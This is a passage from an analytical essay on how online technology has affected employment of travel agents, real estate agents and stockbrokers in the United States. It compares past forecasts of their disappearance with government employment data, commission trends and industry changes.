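| 1997 | 191,600 |
| 2000 | 185,200 |
| 2003 | 132,900 |
| 2007 | 120,900 |
| 2010 | 92,600 |
| 2014 | 95,900 |
| 2019 | 107,000 |
| 2021 | 68,900 |
| 2023 | 98,500 |
| 2025 | 93,800 |

Travel agencies were still growing when Larry Press wrote in 1994 that they might disappear. By 1997 they had 13 percent more jobs, and Hal Varian's suggestion that there might be many more agents seemed the better forecast. By 2014 employment was 43 percent below its 1994 level, well past the one-third threshold of the lenient reading. But the decline had stopped by then, and apart from the pandemic, the industry has had between 92,000 and 108,000 jobs in every year since 2010.

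These figures include managers and bookkeepers but leave out travel agents who work in other industries. The number of travel agents has fallen somewhat more. The employer survey, which omits the self-employed, found 124,000 travel agents in 2000, according to Travel Weekly's *How many travel agents are there?*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* gives 103,840, the May 2011 edition 67,490 and the May 2021 edition 37,190. For 2025, the bureau's *Travel Agents* gives 61,500 jobs, 12 percent of them held by the self-employed. That leaves about 54,000 on payrolls, less than half the number in 2000.

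The Bureau's record in projecting travel agent jobs is poor. The table compares three of its ten-year projections with the industry series.

| Period | Projected change in travel agent jobs | What happened to jobs in travel agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | +1 percent | −16 percent |
| 2014–24 | −12 percent | +2 percent |
| 2019–29 | −26 percent | −12 percent by 2025 |

The first projection came shortly before the financial crisis, when agencies lost 28,500 jobs in two years. By the time the Bureau was projecting a steep decline, the number of agency jobs had stopped falling. The comparison is a little unfair, since the projections cover the occupation and the outcomes cover the industry. Payroll jobs for travel agents fell by about 15 percent between 2012 and 2025, while all jobs in travel agencies fell by 6 percent, so the projected 12 percent decline may have been more accurate than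 it looks. The 2019–29 projection period does not end for several years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects almost no change in the number of travel agent jobs. Its 2025–35 projection adds 100 jobs to a base of 61,500. Its 2024–34 projection was a rise of 2 percent, according to the pay-data site WageDex. The Bureau expects people to keep wanting advice about unusual destinations and help when a trip goes wrong, but thinks online tools, including artificial intelligence, may limit demand for agents.

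### The reported revival

Some recent news reports are far more positive. Fortune (2025) published a LinkedIn list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States, with "travel advisor" in fifth place. NBC News also featured the occupation in November 2026, according to Bonfiglio's trade article *NBC News Calls Travel Advisor One of the Fastest-Growing Jobs*.

The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* reports that the number of travel agents rose 63 percent between 2024 and 2025. It credits the figure to *The Wall Street Journal* in a sentence that also mentions LinkedIn, so it is unclear who did the counting. Hospitality Today's *Travel advisers are thriving in the age of AI* (2026), which summarizes a *Journal* article, says the number jumped "sharply" in 2025 but gives no percentage or source. Bloomberg found that the number of people calling themselves travel agents or advisers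 on LinkedIn had grown by more than 50 percent in three years, a figure repeated in Travel Agent Central's *Editor's Note*. If the 63 percent figure also comes from LinkedIn, the two are hard to reconcile, because a rise that large in one year would leave little or no growth in the other two.

Government figures show no such jump. Jobs in travel agencies fell from 97,900 in 2024 to 93,800 in 2025. In the household survey, the number of women working full time as travel agents fell from 49,000 to 48,000, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026). Agencies had added nearly 30,000 jobs between 2021 and 2023, but that only made up for most of the jobs they had lost in the pandemic.

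Newspapers reported a comeback in 2017 as well. *Wall Street Journal Broadcasts Resurgence Of Travel Agents* (D'Ambrosio, 2017) described a *Journal* video about it, and TravelAge West cited a Census count of 118,974 agents in 2015, up 18 percent in a year. Agencies did have 16 percent more jobs in 2017 than in 2010, but the growth stopped in 2017, and the number was slightly lower in 2019.

Independent contractors account for part of the disagreement. Many agents now work from home and book through a host agency, a larger firm that lets them use its accreditation and systems. The employer survey misses them because they are not on the host's payroll, and ARC's count of agencies misses them too. According to Travel Weekly, the franchise group Cruise Planners sold $206 million of travel in one year through 900 franchisees without having an ARC number. Newer host agencies are easy to join,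 and Fora, founded in 2021, says that 97 percent of its agents are new to the work. A teacher who arranges a few cruises a year can call herself a travel advisor on LinkedIn and may not mention the work to a government interviewer.

The number of contractors is uncertain. Travel Weekly cited a figure of 40,000 independent agents in about 2012, which it attributed to the Bureau, and added 64,000 employees to argue that the trade still had more than 100,000 people. That total can't be compared with the 124,000 employees of 2000, because there were independent agents in 2000 too. The Bureau's latest table implies only about 7,400 self-employed travel agents. ASTA's *2024 Fact Sheet* (2024) says that the society and its affiliates represent 190,000 advisors, three times the Bureau's figure for the whole occupation.

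These counts differ partly in how much work someone must do to be counted as a travel agent. Travel Weekly found that about 103,000 Americans held an industry identity card that required at least $5,000 in earnings from selling travel, which part-time agents could meet.

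## What happened to real estate agents

Most of the lists that predicted the end of travel agents also included real estate agents. The United States now has about half as many travel agency jobs as it had in 2000, but about a third more jobs in real estate agents' offices. The web changed how people look for homes, much as the forecasters expected, but it did not lead many of them to buy or sell without an agent.

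### A forecast with a price list

The most detailed forecast came from two academics writing for a research centre at Texas A&M University. In *The Coming Downsizing in Real Estate*, Baen and Guttery (1996) argued that agents, appraisers, lenders and title companies get work partly because buyers and sellers lack information, and predicted that the web would soon supply it. The number of real estate websites had grown from about 100 in January 1995 to more than 8,000 just over a year later. American agents charged 6 to 7 percent of the price, compared with 3 percent in Britain, and Baen and Guttery knew of no evidence that Americans got better service.

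They expected the number of people and firms involved in a sale to fall from more than 16 to about five. They also estimated the change in each charge for a $100,000 home. The last column of the table gives rough recent charges, which vary a good deal between states.

| Item | 1996 | Forecast | Typical in recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' commission | $6,000 | $3,500 | $5,000–5,500 per $100,000 |
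| Mortgage application | $350 | $0 | Often no separate charge |
| Appraisal | $300 | $25 | $300–600 |
| Home inspection | $150 | $0 | $300–500 |
| Loan origination | $1,000 | $200 | Often 0.5–1 percent of the loan |
| Title insurance and miscellaneous | $1,200 | $300 | Often $1,000 or more |
| Mortgage servicing, per year | $250 | $0 | About 0.25 percent of the loan |
| Total | $9,250 | $4,025 | |
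| Time to close | 4–6 weeks | 10 days | About six weeks with a mortgage |

Only the application fee has come close to the forecast. An appraisal probably costs less in real terms than it did in 1996, because consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, but nobody gets one for $25. Cash buyers can sometimes close in ten days, but buyers with a mortgage still wait about as long as they did in 1996 because lenders still require a valuation, a title search and proof of income. Most sales still involve two agents, a lender, an appraiser, an inspector, a title company and an insurer, so the forecast of five parties was also wrong.

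The commission was the largest item, and Baen and Guttery based their $3,500 figure on what agents charged abroad. The average American rate fell from 6.1 percent in 1991 to 5.1 percent in 2004, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Real Estate Brokerage* (2005), which used figures from the consultancy REAL Trends. Most estimates since then have stayed between 5 and 5.5 percent. Agents still earn more per sale because house prices have risen so much. A 5 percent commission on a $425,000 home is $21,250, while the $6,000 commission of 1996 would be worth between $12,000 and $13,000 today.

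Baen and Guttery predicted much more accurately how people would use the technology. They foresaw that anyone would be able to look up listings, interior photographs, crime figures, school results and past prices, and that buyers would visit fewer houses as a result. They thought this would transfer power, and then money, from agents to their customers.

A banking official told the writer Angelo LaDuca that within five years 70 percent of appraisals would be in a simple, automated format. The official had some grounds for this. Freddie Mac, one of the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, was already valuing homes by computer in 100 counties and planned to reach 350 by the end of 1996. But in 2001 lenders still sent appraisers to most homes. Freddie Mac and its counterpart Fannie Mae came closest to the forecast in early 2021, twenty years late, when they waived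 the appraisal on nearly half the loans they bought. Most of those loans were refinancings, and the share of loans with waivers fell when the refinancing boom ended. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, a federal guide to occupations, now lists average projected growth for appraisers and assessors from 2025 to 2035, and slower growth for real estate agents.

The employment forecast was less definite than the price list. Baen and Guttery wrote in their summary that the number of people working in real estate "will decline significantly", but they expected only "a gradual decline" for agents and gave no date. The journal version, *The Coming Downsizing of Real Estate* (Baen and Guttery, 1997), changed "will" to "should" and said that buyers and sellers "may eventually" receive the savings.

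### A second opinion from commercial property

*The Impact of New Information Technologies on the Commercial Brokerage Industry* (2001), by Joseph Gyourko and Asuka Nakahara of the Wharton School, reached a different conclusion about the brokers who lease and sell offices and warehouses. It said economic history shows that intermediaries are "very difficult to eliminate". The educational foundation of the brokers' trade society paid for the study, which is a reason for caution, though the study also told brokers to expect lower fees.

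According to Gyourko and Nakahara, carrying out deals took perhaps two-thirds of a broker's day but accounted for a much smaller share of the commission's value. Finding and winning clients took less than a quarter of the day and accounted for about half the value. They therefore expected firms to hand the routine work to software and junior staff and keep the senior broker. They also pointed out that a badly negotiated lease can cost a company far more than the whole commission. A tenant who dismisses the broker to save money takes on that risk, which is greatest on large, unusual deals.

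They thought a discount broker could succeed with small and standard deals, as Charles Schwab had with shares, if it cut fees by about 30 percent. They did not expect a purely online brokerage soon, and one well-financed attempt, Zethus, had just failed. Nakahara explained in *New Research Charts a Cyber Course for Brokers* (Arend, 2001) that such a firm would need property to become a commodity, "and that is a long way off".

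Gyourko and Nakahara also estimated the effect on leasing commissions, which were about $9 billion a year. They assumed these would grow half a percentage point a year more slowly than the economy, which would leave them about $300 million, or less than 3 percent, lower after five years than they would otherwise have been. Nobody can check this estimate properly because, as they complained, there is hardly any reliable data on commercial commissions.

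Their other forecasts have a mixed record. They expected specialist firms to take over much of the market research that brokerages did for themselves, and one of their examples, CoStar, became the dominant supplier and bought the listing site LoopNet in 2012. They were right that the online brokerage would not replace the broker. They also expected many brokers to start charging by the hour or the project, as lawyers do, but brokers are still normally paid by commission on leases and sales.

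### Counting the agents

The table uses three counts. The first, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Real Estate and Rental and Leasing*, covers everyone working in agents' and brokers' offices, including clerks and the unincorporated self-employed. The second, from FRED, is the household survey's estimate of agents and brokers who work full time for a wage or salary. The third is membership of the National Association of Realtors. The membership figures for 2006 and 2012 come from the association's monthly counts, and the earlier ones come from the Department of Justice's *NAR Membership 1908-2005*.

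| Year | Jobs in agents' offices | Full-time employees | Association members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 307,000 | – | 719,673 |
| 2000 | 337,100 | 325,000 | 766,560 |
| 2006 | 472,400 | 497,000 | 1,357,732 (December) |
| 2012 | 322,700 | 328,000 | 988,875 (January) |
| 2022 | 497,100 | 512,000 | 1,600,886 (October) |
| Latest | 476,500 (2024) | 456,000 (2025) | 1,439,163 (June 2026) |

The October 2022 figure, the association's record high, comes from The Real Deal's *Rounding NAR membership at the expense of transparency* (2026). The latest figure comes from *Even in a Tougher Market, REALTORS® Are Holding Their Ground*, published by GAAR, the Realtors' association for greater Albuquerque. In an indexed version of the first series, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics updated in June 2026, jobs in agents' offices fell another 2.7 percent in 2025.

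All three sources show that the trade has grown since 2000, but their counts differ widely. The narrowest, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, found 41,070 brokers and 157,630 sales agents on payrolls in the real estate industry in 2025, fewer than 200,000 in all. The bureau's *Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents* also counts employees in other industries and the self-employed, who hold 54 percent of the jobs, for a total of 532,200 in 2024. The association's membership is 2.7 times that total and seven times the payroll count.

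Some members manage or appraise property, and many sell very little. About four million existing homes are sold each year, and each sale has a buyer's side and a seller's side, so the 1.44 million members average fewer than six sides each. Yet *NAR 2026 member profile shows Realtors more experienced* (Han, 2026) reports that the typical member in the association's own survey handled nine in 2025. Busy agents are probably more likely to respond, which would raise the survey figure.

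Oddly, the household survey also shows more than twice as many full-time employees as the employer survey shows payroll jobs of any kind. This is probably because many contractors tell the interviewer that they are employees of the brokerage.

### The housing cycle

Housing booms and busts have moved these figures far more than any website has. Americans bought about seven million existing homes in 2005 but only a little over four million in 2008, and agents' offices lost 32 percent of their jobs between 2006 and 2012. That loss almost meets the one-third threshold of the lenient reading, so someone who checked Dubner and Levitt's "Endangered Species" column six years after it appeared could easily have decided that it had come true. But agents returned when buyers did, and by 2021 their offices had more jobs than at the previous peak.

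Comparing similar points in the cycle removes some of this noise. Jobs in agents' offices rose by 13 percent from the low of 1992 to the low of 2012, and by 5 percent from the peak of 2006 to the peak of 2022.

The current slump allows a better test because the country is selling about as many existing homes as it did in 1995, just before the web became popular. National Association of Home Builders (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.98 million existing-home sales in August, and GAAR describes the recent pace as the slowest since 1995. Yet agents' offices had 48 percent more jobs in 2025 than in 1995, and the National Association of Realtors has twice as many members. Both numbers should have fallen if technology had reduced the labour in each sale. The average Realtor now sells about half as many homes as in 1995, whereas Baen and Guttery had expected each agent to sell more and the number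 of agents to fall as a result.

Higher home prices probably explain most of the growth in jobs. The median existing home cost roughly $110,000 in 1995 and $414,000 in 2025. Although the commission rate fell somewhat, total commissions rose by about half after inflation, close to the growth in jobs. Hsieh and Moretti found the same pattern when they compared Boston and Minneapolis. The web may well save agents many hours on each sale, but almost anyone can become an agent after a short course and an exam, so the time saved can draw in more agents instead of lowering fees.

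### How agents kept their place

Agents own the main source of listings, the multiple listing service. In most American towns, brokers run this shared database, where they post the homes they are selling and any other member can bring a buyer. Until 2024, each listing had to include an offer of payment to the buyer's agent. If a seller agreed to pay 6 percent on a $400,000 house, the listing broker might offer half of the $24,000 to the broker who found the buyer. Each broker would then share their $12,000 with the agent who had done the work.

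This arrangement made it hard to compete on price. The buyer never saw a bill, so he had little reason to look for a cheaper agent or go without one. A listing broker who wanted to charge less could give up part of his own half, but if he cut the buyer's agent's half, buyers' agents might take their clients elsewhere. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) examined about 650,000 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes that offered buyers' agents a lower commission were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer to do so. New brokerages that charged less also grew more slowly than similar ones that charged the usual rate.

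In 1996 the Realtors' association was still trying to keep listings away from the public. Baen and Guttery described its planned network, which would charge agents $180 a year plus $8 an hour, while a rival website posted any listing for 15 cents. They thought the industry "may be close to imploding" over whether to make listings public. Instead, brokers put their listings on public websites, and after the Justice Department sued, the association agreed in 2008 to stop letting brokers withhold listings from online competitors.

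Publishing the listings did agents little harm, because the most successful websites depended on them for revenue. Zillow, which opened to the public in 2006, shows buyers almost every home for sale and an estimate of its value for free. It earns its money mainly from agents, who either pay for the names of people who ask about a house or give Zillow a share of the commission when one of those people buys. Zillow has therefore become a new intermediary that does much of the work of finding homes and matching them with buyers, but it still sends those buyers to agents. Travel websites, by contrast, took customers from travel agents by selling tickets directly to travelers.

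Sellers have become less willing to sell without an agent. According to the National Association of Realtors' *2025 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers* (2025), 91 percent of recent sellers used an agent and 5 percent sold their homes themselves, the lowest share on record. In 2001 the association's survey put that share at 13 percent. Florida Realtors (2025) notes that it has been shrinking for four decades, so the decline began well before the web, which did not reverse it. Buyers have also become more likely to use an agent. Catarevas (2025), in *Overwhelming Majority of Buyers/Sellers Want Representation*, reports that 88 percent did, up from 69 percent in 2001. All these percentages come from the agents' own trade body, but the direction is too consistent to dismiss.

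### Whether agents earn their fee

Sellers might keep hiring agents because agents get them a better price, but the price gap in the association's survey does not measure what an agent adds. GAAR's *NAR 2025 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers* gives a median price of $360,000 for homes that owners sold themselves and $425,000 for those sold with an agent. The two groups of homes differ, and many owners who sell alone are selling to a friend or relative, sometimes at a favourable price.

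Igal Hendel, Aviv Nevo and François Ortalo-Magné made a much fairer comparison in *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (2009). In Madison, Wisconsin, an unusually popular local website let owners advertise their homes for a flat fee of about $150. The three economists matched its listings with those in the brokers' database for 1998 to 2004. They allowed for differences between houses and for the possibility that people who sell their own homes are better bargainers than average.

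Owners who used the website got prices no lower than those who used agents, before commission. On a $200,000 house, saving the commission left them up to $12,000 better off. But they waited longer for a sale and were less likely to get one, and some gave up and hired an agent. The study supports the forecasters' belief that many sellers could manage alone. It also suggests why few try. An owner who has already bought the next house may be happy to pay for a quicker and more certain sale. The study covers only Madison, which had a very good website, and owners elsewhere may have done worse.

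Steven Levitt, who co-wrote the "Endangered Species" column, and Chad Syverson studied the quality of agents' advice in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008). They used data on nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago suburbs, including about 3,300 in which the agent owned the home. After controlling for size, location, condition and many other details in the listings, they found that agents' own homes sold for about 3.7 percent more than their clients' homes and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer.

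On a $300,000 house, a 3.7 percent price difference is $11,100. An agent selling a client's house who keeps a quarter of a 6 percent commission would earn about $167 of that, and might have to hold more open houses and pay for more advertising to get it. Agents therefore have good reason to tell clients to accept the first decent offer, but to hold out for more when selling their own houses. Agents may also maintain their own houses better in ways that listings don't show, which would exaggerate the difference. But the difference was larger where agents had more of an information advantage over their clients, which better upkeep would not obviously explain.

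The full commission doesn't look like a bargain in either study. Agents could keep their customers anyway, because a family that sells a house every ten years or so has little chance to find out how it would have done with a different agent or without one.

### Companies that tried to undercut them

Redfin, founded in Seattle in the early 2000s, put its agents on salaries and at first refunded about two-thirds of its commission to buyers. It built one of the most visited property websites in the country, but visitors mostly looked at houses and then hired someone else. After twenty years, Redfin handled less than 1 percent of American home sales. It dropped most of its refunds and moved many of its agents from salaries to commissions, much like any other brokerage. Rocket, a mortgage company, bought it in 2025 for $1.75 billion.

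Zillow tried to remove the need for a seller's agent. From 2018 it made cash offers for homes based on its own price estimates, and planned to repair and resell them within a few months. Sellers could avoid showings, delays and most of the uncertainty. But unlike an agent, Zillow owned the homes it was selling, so it bore the risk that they would sell for less than it expected. In 2021 its estimates were too high, and it bought thousands of homes for more than it could sell them for. That November it announced that it would close the business, wrote off about $304 million for a single quarter and cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved too hard to predict.

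In Britain, Purplebricks charged sellers a flat fee of around £1,000, which most of them owed whether or not the house sold. Investors valued the company at more than £1 billion in 2017. It expanded to Australia, the United States and Canada, but left the first two in 2019. Its share of British listings peaked at about one in twenty, and in 2023 its owners sold the business to a rival, Strike, for £1. British agents usually charge between 1 and 2 percent, so Purplebricks had less room to undercut them than a discounter would have in the United States. Sellers may also have noticed that the flat fee gave its agents little incentive to get a higher price.

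### The settlement of 2024

Lawyers eventually changed the commission system more than any of these companies did. In October 2023 a federal jury in Missouri found that the Realtors' association and several large brokerages had conspired to keep commissions high, and put the damages at about $1.8 billion. The association settled the following March, agreeing to pay $418 million and to change two rules from August 2024. Brokers may no longer advertise payment for the buyer's agent in their shared databases, and before an agent shows them a home, buyers must sign an agreement that states the agent's fee. Sellers can still pay that fee.

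*The New York Times* reported at the time that economists thought commissions could fall by 30 percent. So far they have hardly changed. According to Redfin, the average buyer's agent commission was about 2.4 percent both before the new rules and a year after them. In late 2025, *Houston Agent Magazine* ran a headline saying the rate had jumped in the third quarter.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked housing counsellors what they had seen since the change. Two-thirds said their clients negotiated fees with agents only sometimes, rarely or never. About half said sellers paid the buyer's agent only sometimes, rarely or never, and the federation describes this practice as much less common than it used to be. Only 9 percent often saw purchases collapse because the buyer could not afford the commission. These answers suggest that the rules have changed who pays the commission more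 than they have changed its size, but they may not describe the whole market, because counsellors mostly meet first-time buyers with modest incomes.

The number of agents has fallen slowly since 2022. Industry commentators expected many agents to leave quickly after the settlement, but Inman's *Decline in NAR Membership, Long Expected, Hasn't Materialized Yet* (2024) reported that this had not happened. The National Association of Realtors (NAR) had removed decades of membership data from its website in April 2024, which made the trend harder to follow. It budgeted for 1.2 million members in 2026, according to Real Estate News (2026), but had 20 percent more than that in June 2026. Membership was then down 10 percent from its peak and less than 2 percent from a year earlier.

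A 10 percent drop in membership is small for a market that has lost about a third of its sales since 2021. After the previous boom, membership fell by more than a quarter. Those who stayed are not prospering, but the median Realtor's income rose slightly in 2025, to $59,200, according to RISMedia's *NAR Reports Realtors Remain Resilient Through Tides of Change*. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment would barely change over ten years, rising 0.8 percent for brokers and 1.7 percent for sales agents, according to WageDex's *Real Estate Broker Job Outlook* (2026).

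The association decided to stop requiring agents to join before they can use the shared listing databases, from January 2026. Agents who joined only for the listings can now leave and keep selling houses, so membership will be a poorer guide to the number of working agents.

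## What happened to stockbrokers and financial advisers

The average commission on an American house sale has fallen by about a sixth since 1991, while the commission on an ordinary share trade has fallen to zero. Stockbrokers therefore faced much more pressure than real estate agents did. The number of Americans working full time as securities sales agents, the official title that covers stockbrokers, has fallen by about half since 2000, while the number working full time as personal financial advisers has about doubled. Some of those advisers are former stockbrokers with a new title.

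### What people expected of online trading

Merrill Lynch was the world's largest full-service brokerage in the 1990s. Its clients paid high commissions for a broker who also offered research and suggestions. John Steffens, the vice chairman in charge of its 14,800 brokers, said in September 1998 that do-it-yourself investing over the internet was a "serious threat to Americans' financial lives" and would not "deliver lasting value" as a business (reprinted in Starr, 1998, *A Threat to Our Financial Lives?*).

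American Banker's *Merrill Vice Chairman Calls Internet Trading Ill-Advised* reports that Steffens supported his view with a study by Brad Barber, a finance professor. The fifth of households that traded most earned 10 percent a year, while the rest of the market earned 17.1 percent. This is evidence against frequent trading, which brokers on commission have a strong incentive to encourage, but Barber had not compared people who used a full-service broker with people who didn't.

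A 1999 *New York Times* article, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Surviving the E-Trading Explosion*, said the internet "could replace the functions of a broker" for many people. The research firm Forrester made a narrower forecast that held up better. In a March 1999 passage quoted in the trade article *Know Thy Enemy*, it told firms like Merrill to change their prices and how they paid brokers. It had found that 19 percent of households with more than $750,000 to invest planned to trade online that year. By June, online trades made up just under one in six stock market trades, according to CNN Money (1999).

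Merrill gave in to online trading in stages. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch Tiptoes Into Online Trading* reported that in March 1999 the firm opened it to 55,000 wealthy customers, about 1 percent of its accounts. These customers did not pay by the trade, so their brokers lost no commission. In June Merrill announced online trading for everyone else at $29.95 a trade. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch Will Offer Online Discount Trading* reported that the firm promised to make up the worst-hit brokers' lost income for up to two years.

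Observers disagreed about how much online firms had hurt full-service brokers. The Motley Fool thought investors were "running from full service brokers", but InvestmentNews' *Market isn't bullish on Merrill but it overlooked its wrap account plan* pointed out that Merrill had gained $9 billion of new brokerage assets in the first quarter of 1999. The analyst Raphael Soifer told InvestmentNews that the customers who cared most about commissions had left long before.

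After the dot-com crash, many amateur investors lost interest in trading. Steffens, who was about to retire, felt that events had proved him right, according to American Banker's *Departing Merrill Exec Feels 'Vindicated' on Web Training*. He was right that many people would still want a broker's help, but wrong about how the business would develop. Charles Schwab now holds more than $10 trillion for its clients, and Bank of America has owned Merrill since 2009.

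### How the price of a trade fell to zero

Before 1975 American brokers could not compete on price, because the New York Stock Exchange set minimum commissions that every member firm had to charge. The commission on 100 shares at $40 was roughly $60, whether or not the client wanted advice. In May 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, abolished the minimums. Large institutions soon negotiated lower rates, but small investors could not, and Merrill Lynch raised some of their charges. This left room for discount brokers such as Schwab, which took orders by telephone and gave no advice.

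| Date | Broker | Commission on a typical small order |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 1975 | Any exchange member | About $60 |
| 1997 | Ameritrade, online | $8 |
| 1998 | Schwab, online | $29.95 |
| 1999 | Merrill Lynch, full service | About $210–240 |
| 1999 | Merrill Lynch, online | $29.95 |
| 2010 | Schwab, online | $8.95 |
| 2017 | Schwab, online | $4.95 |
| October 2019 | Schwab, TD Ameritrade and E*Trade | $0 |

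The full-service figure for 1999 comes from InvestmentNews, which put Merrill's usual charge at seven or eight times its new online price.

In 1999, Michael Anderson, a vice president of Ameritrade, told a conference that he and the chairman had recently discussed free trading. "You never know," he said, according to InvestmentNews' *Online Brokers Turn to — Gasp — Service*. Robinhood, a new firm, opened to the public in 2015 with no commissions, and the big online brokers matched it four years later. Schwab moved first because it relied least on commissions, which brought in only 3 or 4 percent of its revenue, compared with about 15 percent at TD Ameritrade. Within two months of the cuts, TD Ameritrade agreed to a takeover by Schwab.

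Online trading removed the need for a person to take orders, but investors still trade through a brokerage firm, even when they pay no commission. The broker earns interest on the cash that clients leave in their accounts, and many brokers also take payments from the trading firms to which they send orders.

### The trading floor

Some of the most visible job losses were on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Floor brokers took customers' orders to the spot where a share was traded and bargained there over the price. Each specialist ran the market in certain shares, and bought or sold with their own money when no one else would. In 2006 the exchange introduced a "hybrid" system that let computers complete most trades without a floor broker or specialist.

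Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800* reports that 1,366 brokers held seats just before the New York Stock Exchange became a public company, and about 800 a few years later. The share of trades involving specialists fell from one in seven to one in thirty. In April 2007 the Swiss bank UBS cut 23 of its 30 floor staff, including nine of its 16 brokers, according to WatersTechnology's *UBS Cuts NYSE Floor Staff* (2007).

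The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010) reported that about 1,500 people in total worked on the floor, half as many as ten years earlier. The Blue Mountain Eagle's *Why the NYSE Trading Floor Is a Lot Quieter These Days* gives a later count of 300 members, down 78 percent from 1,366, and a peak of about 5,000 people including support staff. Analysts had expected this decline for years, as Sang Lee of the research firm Aite Group said in Euromoney's *Exchange trading*, published as the exchange introduced its hybrid system.

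The pandemic closed the New York Stock Exchange's floor in March 2020, and trading continued without it. Markets Media reported that floor brokers had been handling about a third of the exchange's orders. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, estimated in *NYSE Goes All Electronic* that people were involved in only 1 or 2 percent of American share trading. Both figures can be right because most trading takes place elsewhere and floor brokers now send many of their orders by computer. The economists Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch later found that trading costs and pricing errors rose while the floor was closed, especially around the opening and closing auctions. The remaining floor brokers therefore seem to be useful, but the exchange needs very few of them.

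### Counting brokers and advisers

The trading floor never employed more than a few thousand people, so its decline explains little of what happened to the occupation. The two government surveys are needed for that, but they show opposite results for sales agents.

The household figures below come from FRED and cover full-time employees, while the employer survey covers everyone on a payroll. The employer survey's figures for 2000 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001), and those for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The rest come from the bureau's yearly profiles of the two occupations.

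| Year | Sales agents, household survey | Sales agents, employer survey | Advisers, household survey | Advisers, employer survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 315,000 | 269,310 | 221,000 | 77,420 |
| 2005 | 288,000 | 251,710 | 270,000 | – |
| 2007 | 307,000 | – | 260,000 | 132,460 |
| 2020 | 200,000 | – | 400,000 | 218,050 |
| 2023 | 184,000 | 479,630 | 412,000 | 272,190 |
| 2025 | 156,000 | – | 444,000 | 266,800 |

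Between 2000 and 2023, the number of sales agents fell by 42 percent in the household survey and rose by 78 percent in the employer survey. Banks account for much of the difference. The official category includes people who sell "financial services", such as bank staff who talk customers into new accounts and loans. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* reports about 49,000 sales agents at deposit-taking banks and firms that support lending. The May 2023 edition reports 240,170 for the same two groups. The increase of about 191,000 is 84 percent of the category's growth over that period. Few of these agents are stockbrokers in the sense the forecasters meant. They earned about $81,000 a year on average, compared with $150,000 for sales agents in the securities industry.

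If banks are excluded, the number of securities sales agents in the employer survey probably changed little between 2005 and 2025. Brokerage firms employed 143,160 in 2005, and other parts of the securities industry employed some more. The whole industry employed 173,040 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Securities, Commodity Contracts, and Other Financial Investments and Related Activities*.

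Job titles may therefore explain part of the fall in the household survey. The survey classifies people by how they describe their own work, and many brokers now describe themselves as financial advisers, though their employers may still report them as sales agents. This was already happening in 2000, when the household survey counted nearly three times as many advisers as employers reported, even excluding the self-employed.

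The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also widened its definition of an adviser. In 2000 it covered people who drew up financial plans for clients. By 2023 the bureau had added that advisers "may also buy and sell financial assets for clients", which also describes stockbrokers. Some of the growth in advisers, from 77,420 to 266,800, is probably due to brokers moving into the category. Federal judges encouraged this in 2007 when they struck down a rule that had let brokers charge a yearly fee without registering as investment advisers.

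Adding the two job titles together removes most of this problem. The household survey found 536,000 full-time sales agents and advisers in 2000 and 600,000 in 2025, a rise of 12 percent, less than the growth in total American employment. The last year may exaggerate the shift from agents to advisers, because the number of sales agents dropped from 201,000 to 156,000 in 2025 alone, and samples this small vary a lot from year to year. Between the average of the first three years and that of the last three, sales agents fell by 45 percent, advisers rose by 89 percent and the total rose by 9 percent. Data USA's *Securities, commodities, & financial services sales agents* and its page on advisers also show a shift, with 17 percent fewer sales agents and 41 percent more advisers in 2024 than in 2014.

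The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not at first foresee the split between sales agents and advisers. An edition of its *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents* archived in 2004 projected that employment of sales agents would grow as fast as the average for all occupations. It grew much faster if bank staff are counted, but the household survey shows a fall of 23 percent over the next ten years. The bureau's forecast for advisers was too low: it projected a rise from 271,700 jobs in 2018 to 290,800 in 2028, according to Financial Advisor's *Next Decade Should Have Good Job Opportunities for Advisors*, but the occupation had passed 290,800 by 2024.

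The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since lowered its growth projection for personal financial advisers. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* shows that the bureau projected 10 percent growth from 2024 to 2034, starting from 326,000 jobs. A year later, the bureau's *Personal Financial Advisors* reported 299,400 jobs in 2025 and projected only 1 percent growth by 2035, partly because AI tools might reduce demand.

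### From a charge per trade to a share of the assets

Full-service firms kept their brokers in work by shifting from commissions toward annual fees based on assets. Suppose a client with $300,000 placed ten orders a year. Merrill would collect $2,250 at about $225 an order, or about $300 at its online price of $29.95. If the client instead paid 1 percent of the account each year, Merrill would collect $3,000, even if the client made no trades. InvestmentNews reported in 1999 that Merrill hoped to use cheap online trading to draw customers into these fee-based accounts. Prudential Securities already charged $24.95 a trade plus an annual fee based on assets.

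The new fee changed what brokers had reason to recommend. A broker on commission earns more when clients trade often, even if the trades are bad for them. An adviser who charges 1 percent of the account earns nothing extra from trades and does better when the account grows. But the adviser loses income if the client withdraws money to pay off a mortgage, so the advice still isn't neutral. The fee also rises with the market, much as a real estate agent's commission rises with house prices. If a $300,000 account doubles, the adviser's fee goes from $3,000 to $6,000 for much the same work.

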